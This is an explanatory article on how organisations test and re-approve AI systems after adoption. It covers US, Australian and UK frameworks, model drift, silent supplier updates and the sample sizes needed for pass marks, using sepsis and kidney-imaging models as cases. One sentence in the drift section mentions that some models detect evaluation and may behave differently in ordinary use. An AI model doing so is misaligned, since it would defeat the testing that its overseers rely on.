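# Testing AI systems after an organisation has adopted them, and how results affect approval

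## What it means to approve an AI system, and why testing continues afterwards

Organisations usually buy the artificial intelligence they use in their own work. A hospital buys software that warns of infections, a bank buys a fraud detector, and a government office pays for access to a language model that another company trained and runs. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, and the company that built it is the supplier. Many deployers now adopt AI in stages. They test a system before staff rely on it, someone in authority approves it, and they test it again while it is in use to check whether the approval is still justified.

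An approval here is a recorded decision by an accountable person to accept the risks of a particular use of AI and let it go ahead. The deployer often has to make that decision without being able to inspect the product. It can see the inputs and outputs, but relies on the supplier's claims for most other information.

### Who approves, and what they approve

Several people usually share the work of approving an AI system. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, wrote its *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) for police forces, courts and corrections agencies. Under the framework, the head of the agency accepts the memo that classifies a system's risk and approves deployment after a pilot. Lawyers approve the contract wording and can recommend rejection. Project managers and IT staff, who are closest to the performance figures, certify that users have been trained and later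 recommend continuing or ending the use based on the system's performance, but someone further from those figures decides.

Hospitals tend to make committees responsible for AI. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, suggest a group of executives, clinicians, IT specialists and compliance staff who keep the hospital's board informed. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each AI use covered by the government's policy to have a named "accountable use case owner", whose email address goes into a register. Agencies may split the role, for example between a business manager and a technical one.

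These people approve a use case, meaning one AI system applied to one purpose in one setting. The same language model can draft a newsletter and rank claims for disability payments, but mistakes in the two tasks have very different consequences, so approval for the newsletter does not cover ranking claims. The Australian register also treats each use separately. Each entry describes what the AI does and why the agency wants it done, and includes the name of the underlying product as a detail.

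### Clearance, authorisation and acceptance of risk

People also use the word "approval" for at least two other decisions, and a deployer that mistakes either one for its own decision will skip a step.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for the market, including those that contain AI. Clearance applies to the product in general and does not establish how well it will work in a given hospital. The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers and others evaluate many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, methods that "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". A specialist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) pointed out that American laboratories already have to validate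 and oversee even FDA-approved tests locally.

US federal agencies call a security office's permission to run a computer system an Authority to Operate. OPM, the federal personnel office, requires one for every AI system before deployment. An authorised system can still do its job badly, and the agency may not know that it contains AI. USDA, the agriculture department, planned in fiscal year 2026 to identify which of its authorised systems contained AI.

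Even when an AI system has clearance or security authorisation, the deployer still has to decide whether to accept the risk of a particular use. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) makes this point about security authorisation in a footnote.

### An invented benefits office

The later calculations use an invented example with round numbers. A government benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. It has bought an AI system that sends each claim either to quick payment or to a caseworker for a closer look. Before approval, the office tested the system and found that it sorted 5% of claims incorrectly. The director accepted that error rate, which became the baseline against which the office compares later results. An error costs $200 on average. The fallback, if the office switches the AI off, is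 for staff to sort the claims by hand.

At 5% the system makes 500 errors a month, which cost $100,000. Every further percentage point adds 100 errors and $20,000 a month.

In pre-approval testing, staff run old claims with known answers through the AI and count its mistakes before the office puts it into full use. Periodic testing is a planned test of the system in use, which the office repeats at intervals or after set events. For instance, experienced caseworkers might sort a fresh sample of claims every quarter without seeing the AI's answers, and then compare the results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement after deployment, including periodic tests and whatever the office tracks between them, such as a daily count of claims sent to quick payment. If the share of claims sent to quick payment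 jumped from 60% to 75% overnight, the office would know that something had changed, but not whether the AI was wrong more often.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

Testing continues after approval because the claims, the software and the staff's habits change, and because the original test may not have been good.

An AI system's inputs change over time, and sometimes the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes too. Both kinds of change are called drift. The benefits office would see drift if a large factory closed and thousands of people with redundancy pay made claims, or if a new law changed who qualifies, so that an identical form now deserved a different answer. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, reports significant shifts from changes in demographics, in where patients were admitted from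 and in laboratory tests.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed validation, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. One system estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kopanitsa used the area under the curve to measure how well it ranked patients. This is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.80 at validation to 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and what then happens, worsened faster, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have noticed the decline late. The calibration slope, which should be near 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69, which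 means that the predicted risks had become too extreme.

Changes in the patients accounted for little of the decline. It was much more closely associated with missing and late data, such as vital signs not yet entered or laboratory results still pending when the model ran. These are associations from four systems in one organisation, and some of the apparent early drop may have occurred because validation overstated the models' performance. The ranking score of a diagnostic tool for outpatient clinics fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, treats decline over time as a risk, not a certainty. It cites research that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions against reading that figure as a forecast for pathology tools.

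Suppliers change AI systems after customers have approved them. These changes are hardest to see with hosted AI, which runs on the supplier's computers. The customer's software uses the model through a connection called an API, at a fixed address called an endpoint, and the supplier can change the model without changing the address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs), gives safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure changes as suppliers' reasons. It also cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered standing instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

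For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model gave to its next fragment of text. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, which belonged to seven of the ten suppliers. They had no list of actual changes to check these against, and their detection threshold was high enough to miss small ones. A shift in probabilities also doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a clearly harmful change in GPT-4, whose share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The test ran the code exactly as delivered, so a change in formatting alone could count as failure, but such a change would still have caused problems for a deployer whose software ran the code automatically.

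Even suppliers can be slow to notice when a system's answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude between August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. A benefits office with complaints from a dozen caseworkers has far less evidence to go on. For approvals, this means that the system in the compliance file may not be the one that is running, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

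People may start using the system differently, or for more tasks. Suppose the benefits office ran its test with caseworkers who read each file and overruled the AI when it looked wrong. A year later they are busy and the AI is usually right, so they accept its answers without checking. The model is as accurate as before, but the errors that caseworkers used to catch now reach claimants. Or a manager starts using the same software for housing claims, which is a new use case even though nobody has bought anything. General-purpose tools such as chatbots make this kind of spread very easy. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix J* (2026) observes that staff can apply them to an open-ended range of tasks "without any single procurement decision triggering review", and that each time they do, they implicitly judge the tool fit for the purpose. In effect, they approve a new use case without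 testing it or recording the decision.

Later testing can find a problem that the first test missed, even if nothing has changed since. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, reported an area under the curve of 76–83% for its sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the figure was 63% when researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital checked the model on nearly 40,000 of their own hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

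Testing can also miss a fault that affects only rare cases. If one claim in 500 comes from a seasonal worker and the AI gets every one of them wrong, the benefits office makes 20 such errors a month. Yet a test on 500 randomly chosen claims has about a 37% chance of including none from seasonal workers. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use.

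Which of these problems the office can detect in a retest depends on the claims it uses. If it reruns its original test claims, it can detect that the supplier has changed the model, but not that new claims look different. With a fresh sample it can detect the effects of both changes, but it can't tell them apart from that test alone. With either method, it will miss the trouble in housing if it doesn't test housing claims.

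### A number and a decision

Suppose the office does test again and finds an error rate of 7%. That is 700 errors a month instead of the 500 the director accepted, and it adds $40,000 a month in costs. The test result does not by itself change the approval, which is a decision that stands until someone with the authority to change it reconsiders it. Someone must therefore see the result and have a duty to act on it.

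Often nobody is responsible for monitoring an AI system after it is adopted. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in medical AI and found no well-established system of monitoring among them, although nearly all knew that models can deteriorate. One machine-learning researcher did not think the job belonged to researchers. Others thought hospital IT departments were too busy maintaining old software, and doubted that doctors had the time or expertise. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum". One computer scientist remembered a hospital laboratory system, not necessarily an AI one, that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to remark that the data made no sense. The study also describes an incentive not to monitor, because an institution that never looks for failures may escape liability for harms it can claim not to have known about.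 The sample is small and leans towards academics, but this incentive is plausible well beyond it.

Australia has tried to create the duty by rule. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. Its part on impact assessment, the *AI use case impact assessment*, requires agencies to re-validate their assessment of a use when its scope, usage or operation materially changes. They must also review high-risk uses at least every 12 months and report to a board or senior executive on whether the system is working as intended. This ensures that someone reads the result, but it doesn't settle how bad the result must be before that person has to act. At the benefits office, nobody has to act on the 7% error rate unless the director's approval included a trigger, an error rate fixed in advance at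 which the director must reopen the decision.

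## How adoption frameworks divide approval into stages

An adoption framework is a set of rules or advice for bringing AI into an organisation's work. It usually contains several approval points, where work stops until someone reviews the evidence and decides whether to continue. A good framework would have required the director of the benefits office to choose a trigger before the AI went into use. Most of the frameworks below leave that to the director.

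One of the fullest examples is M-25-21, a memorandum on AI that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. OMB is the White House office that oversees how US federal agencies operate.

### Who has to follow M-25-21

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes M-25-21 as binding guidance for federal agencies. M-25-21 replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that Friedler had contributed to. Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change between the two memoranda. Under both, an agency must carry out minimum practices or stop using the AI.

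The rules cover AI that agencies buy or build, but not national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not use it to demand a new test after a federal AI system mishandled their case.

OMB does not appear to have amended the memorandum since. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which the personnel office sent to agencies that August, still treats the April 2025 text as the governing version. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract terms for large language models, but in a separate memorandum that lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

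### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The minimum practices apply only to "high-impact" uses. OMB defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights, access to government services, and health and safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and deciding who can receive benefits.

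To overcome the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the chief AI officer, whom every agency must appoint, why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can revisit that conclusion at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on what counts as a principal basis for a decision. OMB notes that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In OPM's view, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and can justify the decision from them. On this reading, an AI system that screens résumés, proposes which applicants to reject or even ranks candidates can fall outside the high-impact category. But OPM says the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without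 examining the record. OPM consulted OMB on these views, but they are not OMB's official determinations.

Suppose the benefits office were a federal agency. It sends 60% of claims to quick payment, and if nobody examines those files, the AI's output looks very much like a principal basis for paying them. For the other claims, a caseworker reads the file, and the office could argue that the caseworker's judgement is the basis. That argument would fail if busy caseworkers began to accept the AI's answers without checking them. OPM's optional model wording for these classifications commits an official who uses it to revisit the classification if tests or audits show that human review is not working as described. A bad test result could then bring all the minimum practices into force.

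### Pilots

An agency may want to try an AI system on real work before it has the evidence for full approval. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
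- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so in practice the chief AI officer decides how much an agency can do without the usual evidence. If a benefits office tried AI on 500 claims for a month, the pilot would plainly be limited. But a year-long pilot could sort 3,000 claims a month, and at a 5% error rate it would get 1,800 of 36,000 claims wrong before the office needed an impact assessment.

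Australia has a narrower exemption. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, agencies don't have to apply the government's AI policy to early-stage experiments, provided the experiments don't commit the agency to going ahead, risk harming anyone, or add to privacy and security risks. A pilot on live benefit claims could qualify for the American exemption but probably not the Australian one, because a wrong answer could delay someone's payment.

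### From the first test to the signature

Before an agency deploys a high-impact use of AI, it must test the AI and prepare plans to reduce the risks. OMB wants both the testing and the plans to reflect the real-world outcomes the agency expects. An agency that cannot see the source code, the model or the data must still test, either by sending queries to the AI and observing the outputs or by giving evaluation data to the supplier and getting the results back. Testing through the supplier is less work, but the company selling the product then runs the test and sees the questions. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on the test data. The memorandum does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of test cases.

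The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which brings together the evidence for approval. The assessment sets out the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must include a schedule for periodic reassessment, but each agency chooses the interval.

The agency also has to plan to reassess the AI after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update to the AI, or a change in how the agency uses it, that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Extending the benefits office's AI to housing claims would probably count.

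Someone inside the agency who was not involved in development must then review the assessment and point out any concerns or gaps. The agency files these comments with the assessment and shows them to the person who will accept the risk, but the reviewer has no veto. Read literally, the independence requirement is also weak for a system the agency has bought, because the supplier developed it. A manager who chose the product and argued for buying it could arguably be the reviewer.

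Finally, an official signs to accept the risk. OMB wants this decision made at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by someone accountable for the results of the work itself. At the benefits office, that might be the manager responsible for paying claims correctly and on time. That manager knows the harm errors do, but may also have a backlog to clear. The acceptance has no expiry date, although an agency that ignored its own reassessment schedule would arguably breach the minimum practices.

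### Monitoring and the duty to stop

Once a high-impact AI system is in use, the agency must test it and have people review it periodically "where feasible". OMB requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the AI, its setting or its data. If monitoring reveals a problem, the agency must apply "appropriate mitigations". The agency must also train the people who operate the AI, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal against decisions that harm them.

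OMB's most definite rule about stopping requires an agency to safely discontinue the AI if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices. The rule concerns procedure, so an agency that never wrote an impact assessment would have to switch off even a very accurate system. Declining performance does not break this rule as long as the agency keeps up the required practices. Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that they were following the practices.

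The memorandum's opening pages set a looser requirement for poor results. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level", a level OMB does not define, and must stop using the AI if they cannot properly reduce the risks.

If the benefits office's plan stated that staff would go back to sorting by hand above 6%, the later test result of 7% would require them to do so. If the plan only repeated OMB's phrase about an appropriate level, the director could order a repair, or decide that 7% was still acceptable and keep using the system. Either choice could comply with the memorandum.

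### Waivers

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices, including testing and monitoring, for a particular AI application. OMB requires a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate this decision.

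The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, track it centrally and publish a summary with the reasons. Every year, the chief AI officer must certify that the waiver is still valid. A significant change in how the agency uses the AI also requires a new review of the waiver. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the waiver process from the Biden-era memorandum but added an explicit requirement to disclose waivers publicly.

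An agency that skips a test under a waiver must justify the omission again every year, while an agency that runs the test and receives an ordinary approval can choose when to reassess its use of the AI system.

Agencies can also write waivers into their own rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects that these waivers don't require independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

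The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly certification and reporting requirements appear to still apply when the department waives a minimum practice. They do not clearly apply when it waives its own additional rules, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

### Australia's policy and technical standard

Australia splits the approval stages between a compulsory policy and a voluntary technical standard. Under the policy, the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to finish an impact assessment and carry out the agreed risk treatments before they deploy any AI use the policy covers. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to identify which of their existing uses are covered and apply the policy to them.

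The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) contains the detail on testing. Its 148 criteria cover a system from design to decommissioning. Many contain the word "must", but this binds only agencies that have adopted the standard, since the standard's *Introduction* makes agencies "that adopt the standard" accountable for meeting it. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* page, an addendum for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) keeps the existing criteria and adds to them.

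The standard ties testing to the first approval decision more directly than M-25-21 does. The Digital Transformation Agency defines formal testing as the phase in which staff freeze the version of a system and evaluate the outcomes to decide whether to deploy it. An agency that has bought a system may need to install it in its own environment before formal testing can start. Agencies must also set criteria for judging the model, and the standard suggests including how much error they can tolerate and how often people make mistakes in similar work.

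An agency that goes ahead must introduce the AI in phases, perhaps starting with a small group of users. Before launch, it should check whether it can turn off automatic updates and how they would affect the system.

After deployment, the link between testing and the decision is weaker. An agency must "test periodically" and have "a clear framework to manage any issues", but the standard does not set an interval or name anyone who must reconsider the deployment after a bad result. Agencies must monitor performance and drift against metrics they chose in advance. The standard only recommends that they set alert thresholds and decide who receives the alerts. An agency could therefore test periodically and monitor suitable metrics without having decided how bad a result must be before it acts.

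The standard is more specific about failed software releases. It recommends that agencies define critical failures in advance and have the system return automatically to its last stable version when one occurs. After other failures, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do. The benefits office could treat error rates the same way. For example, staff would immediately return to sorting claims by hand if the error rate exceeded 10%, but would refer a rate of 7% to the director.

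### The UK framework and the Council on Criminal Justice

In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, Boban (2025) sets out a framework for the UK public sector on behalf of a cross-government testing community. Boban describes it as a tool that departments can tailor rather than "a rigid standard". It does not replace their legal duties.

In this framework, major changes and strategic systems usually go through a testing phase that ends with a formal report and a recommendation to deploy, deploy with conditions or do more work. Senior officials or a governance board then decide, and the department records the decision in, for example, meeting minutes or a signed form. The testers are not the people who accept the risk, but they still have to commit to a conclusion, whereas M-25-21 only requires the independent reviewer to identify concerns.

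Before launch, the department also checks whether it could manage without the AI, so that withdrawing it later is a realistic option. Boban recommends looking for ways to override the system, stop it in an emergency and return to manual work. One suggested measure is how long it takes to disable the AI completely. Boban also warns that staff can lose the skills they would need to take over. If nobody at the benefits office could still sort 10,000 claims a month by hand, the director would have little choice but to keep the AI after a bad test.

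A model that is retrained or updated after launch needs new tests and another sign-off. Boban also suggests regular audits, and writes that the AI should "re-earn its safety badge" with each major update or period of time. This is closer to an expiring approval than anything in M-25-21, but departments are free to leave it out.

The Council on Criminal Justice's framework is also voluntary, because a think tank cannot bind police forces or courts. Approval comes after a pilot, so the decision can draw on evidence from real work. M-25-21 allows federal agencies to run a pilot but does not require one. If project managers and IT staff later recommend ending the use, someone with authority has to decide whether to end it, whereas an ordinary monitoring report requires no decision.

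| Framework | Whom it binds | Evidence before full use | Who decides | Evidence once in use | Expiry and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Tests, impact assessment and independent review | The official who accepts the risk; the chief AI officer for pilots and waivers | Testing and human review where feasible; reassessment on the agency's schedule | No fixed expiry; yearly certification of waivers; duty to stop non-compliant uses and to have a plan for poor performance |
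| Digital Transformation Agency, policy | Australian government agencies, for uses within its scope | Finished impact assessment, with agreed risk treatments in place | The agency; a board or senior executive governs high-risk uses | Regular monitoring; at least a yearly review of high-risk uses | Approval continues, but the agency re-validates the assessment after a material change |
| Digital Transformation Agency, technical standard | Agencies that adopt it | Formal test of a fixed version; readiness checks | Business leaders responsible for deployment | Periodic tests; monitoring of performance and drift | No fixed expiry; steps for shutting down, but no test result that requires it |
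| Boban | Nobody; UK public bodies can adapt it | Test report with a recommendation; check of the fallback | A senior official or governance board | Scheduled tests and audits | Suggests that systems re-earn their status after major updates or set periods; advises planning for retirement |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Nobody; for US criminal justice agencies | Risk classification and a pilot | The head of the agency | Performance figures | Staff recommend continuing or ending the use |

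### The case for lighter requirements, and the case against

Supporters of lighter requirements argue mainly that approval takes too long. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* criticises the government's average hiring time of 87 days and says that agencies have been too cautious in interpreting the high-impact standard. That average covers the whole hiring process, so it doesn't show how much time AI testing adds.

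Delay can be expensive, depending on how well the organisation works without the AI. Suppose staff at the benefits office get 8% of claims wrong when they sort by hand. They would make 800 errors a month, compared with 500 with the AI, so each month of extra testing would cost $60,000 in avoidable errors. If staff get only 4% wrong, the same delay would prevent 100 errors and save $20,000, before counting the cost of staff time. The office needs to measure its manual error rate to know which case applies. M-25-21 sensibly has agencies compare the AI's expected benefit with their existing process.

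There is also a good argument for proportionate checks. Boban recommends lighter checks for an assistant that corrects typing errors than for an AI system that diagnoses illness, because the assistant is less critical. Under M-25-21, by contrast, a high-impact use needs all the minimum practices unless the agency obtains a waiver, while other uses need none of them. Other rules may still apply. Even if a hiring tool is not high-impact, for example, OPM tells agencies to verify several things before deployment and periodically afterwards, including whether the tool applies veterans' preference correctly.

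OMB also tells agencies to share AI models across government and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This is reasonable if the uses are in fact similar. Bowman warned Wilkinson that one part of Homeland Security may adopt a model that another part tested for a different mission, and that the original privacy and civil rights analysis might not hold for the new use.

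The main weakness of the lighter approach is that it depends heavily on how a tool is classified. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being labelled high-impact. AI that summarises and recommends job applicants is the clearest example. Anex-Ries generally welcomed OPM's clearer instructions and did not object to agencies using such tools, but thought the tools should come with safeguards.

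OPM answers that an official reviews each applicant's record independently. That is a good answer if the review happens, and OPM sets conditions to make it more likely. For résumé screening, agencies should check accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, so they need some test results to show that the tool is exempt from M-25-21's testing requirements.

The order of the stages makes this harder, because an agency normally classifies a use before testing it. A manager at the benefits office might honestly classify the AI as low-impact because caseworkers can overrule it. A check of 200 files might then find that the AI had made ten errors and caseworkers had corrected only one. That check would take far less work than the full set of practices, and its results would give the office good reason to apply them.

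## Testing before approval

A supplier tests its product on its own cases and scores the results by its own definition of a right answer, so the deployer still needs evidence of how the product will perform on the deployer's cases. Regulatory clearance does not provide that evidence. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

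### When a hospital's figures differ from the supplier's

The first version of Epic's sepsis model scored well below Epic's own figures at the University of Michigan's hospital. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be meaningful to a hospital or its patients. Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

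Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, all of which had done this extra training. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83–0.86 that Epic reported. The first version scored 0.65–0.84 on the same patients.

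Epic's headline figure was about right this time, but a hospital needed more than that figure to use the model. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than expected. Even with the right local threshold, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so each hospital had to plan for many false alarms.

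The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count.

### Setting the pass marks

A test plan starts with the purpose of the system, because the purpose determines which errors matter. The benefits office's AI can send a claim that needed a closer look to quick payment and cause a wrong payment, or it can send a simple claim to a caseworker and delay the payment. An error rate of 5% could mean 400 delays and 100 wrong payments a month, or the reverse. The director may accept one of these results and not the other, so each kind of error needs its own pass mark.

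The office should choose its measures and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a manager who wants the product can look through the results for a measure on which it did well. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* has teams write down target values, such as the maximum acceptable error rate, while they are still planning the project.

A model's score often depends on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis and got areas under the curve of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. They reported all three, but a hospital that chose its definition after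 seeing the results could have reported only the highest.

The pass mark should reflect how much harm an error would do. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images of infants. Clinicians agreed that the model should catch 90% of blocked kidneys, because missing one would be especially harmful, and accepted that it would flag many healthy kidneys as a result.

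The pass mark also depends on how well people do the job now. To measure this, the benefits office can have ordinary staff sort the test claims by hand without seeing the AI's answers. It should then look at the claims where staff and the AI disagreed. If both get 5% wrong, but the AI's errors fall mostly on self-employed people, switching to the AI would move the harm onto one group without reducing it.

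### Assembling the test cases

Test claims should be recent, local and drawn at random from the kind of claims the AI will handle. Testers also need correct answers to compare with the AI's decisions, and the office's past decisions are a poor substitute. If staff got 8% of past claims wrong, an AI that decided every claim correctly would appear to have an 8% error rate. It is better to have two experienced caseworkers decide each test claim separately and then settle any differences.

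The mix of easy and hard cases can change the result a great deal. Under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, the model at Mass General Brigham scored 0.89 overall, but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank most of them low. A benefits test full of routine renewals would inflate the AI's score in the same way.

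A random sample can miss a small group, as with the seasonal workers, and even a perfect result for such a group may rest on very few cases. Kwong and colleagues checked their final model by sex, affected side, make of ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught all six blocked kidneys among the girls, but a model that missed 39% of such cases would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all six.

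The benefits office should add extra claims from small groups, such as seasonal workers, to the test and report their results separately. If it pooled these claims with the rest, the overall error rate would no longer describe a normal month.

Staff should also test the system with inputs that are likely to cause problems. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the example of scans distorted by metal implants. At the benefits office, such inputs might be claims with missing pages or two different dates of birth.

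### How many cases a serious error needs

An AI system with a good average score can still make rare but serious errors. Suppose the worst thing the AI can do is delay an urgent claim from someone who has no money for food. The director will approve the AI only if the office is 95% confident that it delays fewer than 2% of urgent claims.

If the true rate of serious errors is exactly 2%, the AI has a 0.98 chance of handling one urgent claim without a serious error, and a 0.98 × 0.98 chance of handling two. Its chance of handling *n* claims without a serious error is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 0.0503 for 148 claims and 0.0493 for 149. So if the true rate were 2% or more, the AI would have less than a 5% chance of handling 149 randomly chosen urgent claims without a serious error. If it does handle them all without one, the office can, by the usual convention, claim with 95% confidence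 that the rate is below 2%.

For any other maximum rate *p*, the number of cases is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, or roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Claim to support, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Rate below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

One error in 149 claims is weak evidence that an AI's true error rate is below 2%, because an AI with a true rate of 2% would make no more than one error about 20% of the time. The result supports only a claim that the rate is below 3.2%.

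The office might respond by testing another 87 claims. If the AI makes no more errors, it has made one in 236, which looks like a pass in the table. But the AI has now had two chances to pass, and an AI with a true error rate of 2% would pass 7.5% of the time. The office needs to set the number of claims and the number of permitted errors before testing begins.

A rule that permits no errors will also reject many good systems. An AI that delays 0.5% of urgent claims, a quarter of the permitted rate, would still fail the 149-claim test 53% of the time. If the office plans from the start to test 236 claims and permit one error, the same AI would fail 33% of the time, but the larger test takes more staff time.

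The serious error must be possible in all 149 cases, and finding enough such cases is often the hardest part. The office receives only 20 claims a month from seasonal workers, so it would need more than seven months of their claims to support a separate 2% limit for them. A retest needs a different calculation because it is meant to detect a change from the baseline.

### Offline tests

Deployers usually begin with an offline test, in which staff run stored cases through the system. The test is quick and puts nobody at risk, and staff can compare several competing products on the same cases. But stored cases may differ from live ones in ways nobody has noticed.

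Kwong and colleagues' kidney model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, which the researchers had set aside for testing. Between August and December 2020, they ran it on images from new patients without showing the predictions to the clinicians. The score fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the model classed every kidney as blocked.

The new patients were younger, and a larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right. The researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the score rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score recovered to 0.84. An offline test on the original images could not have found this fault, because they were in the format the model had learned from.

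### Silent running

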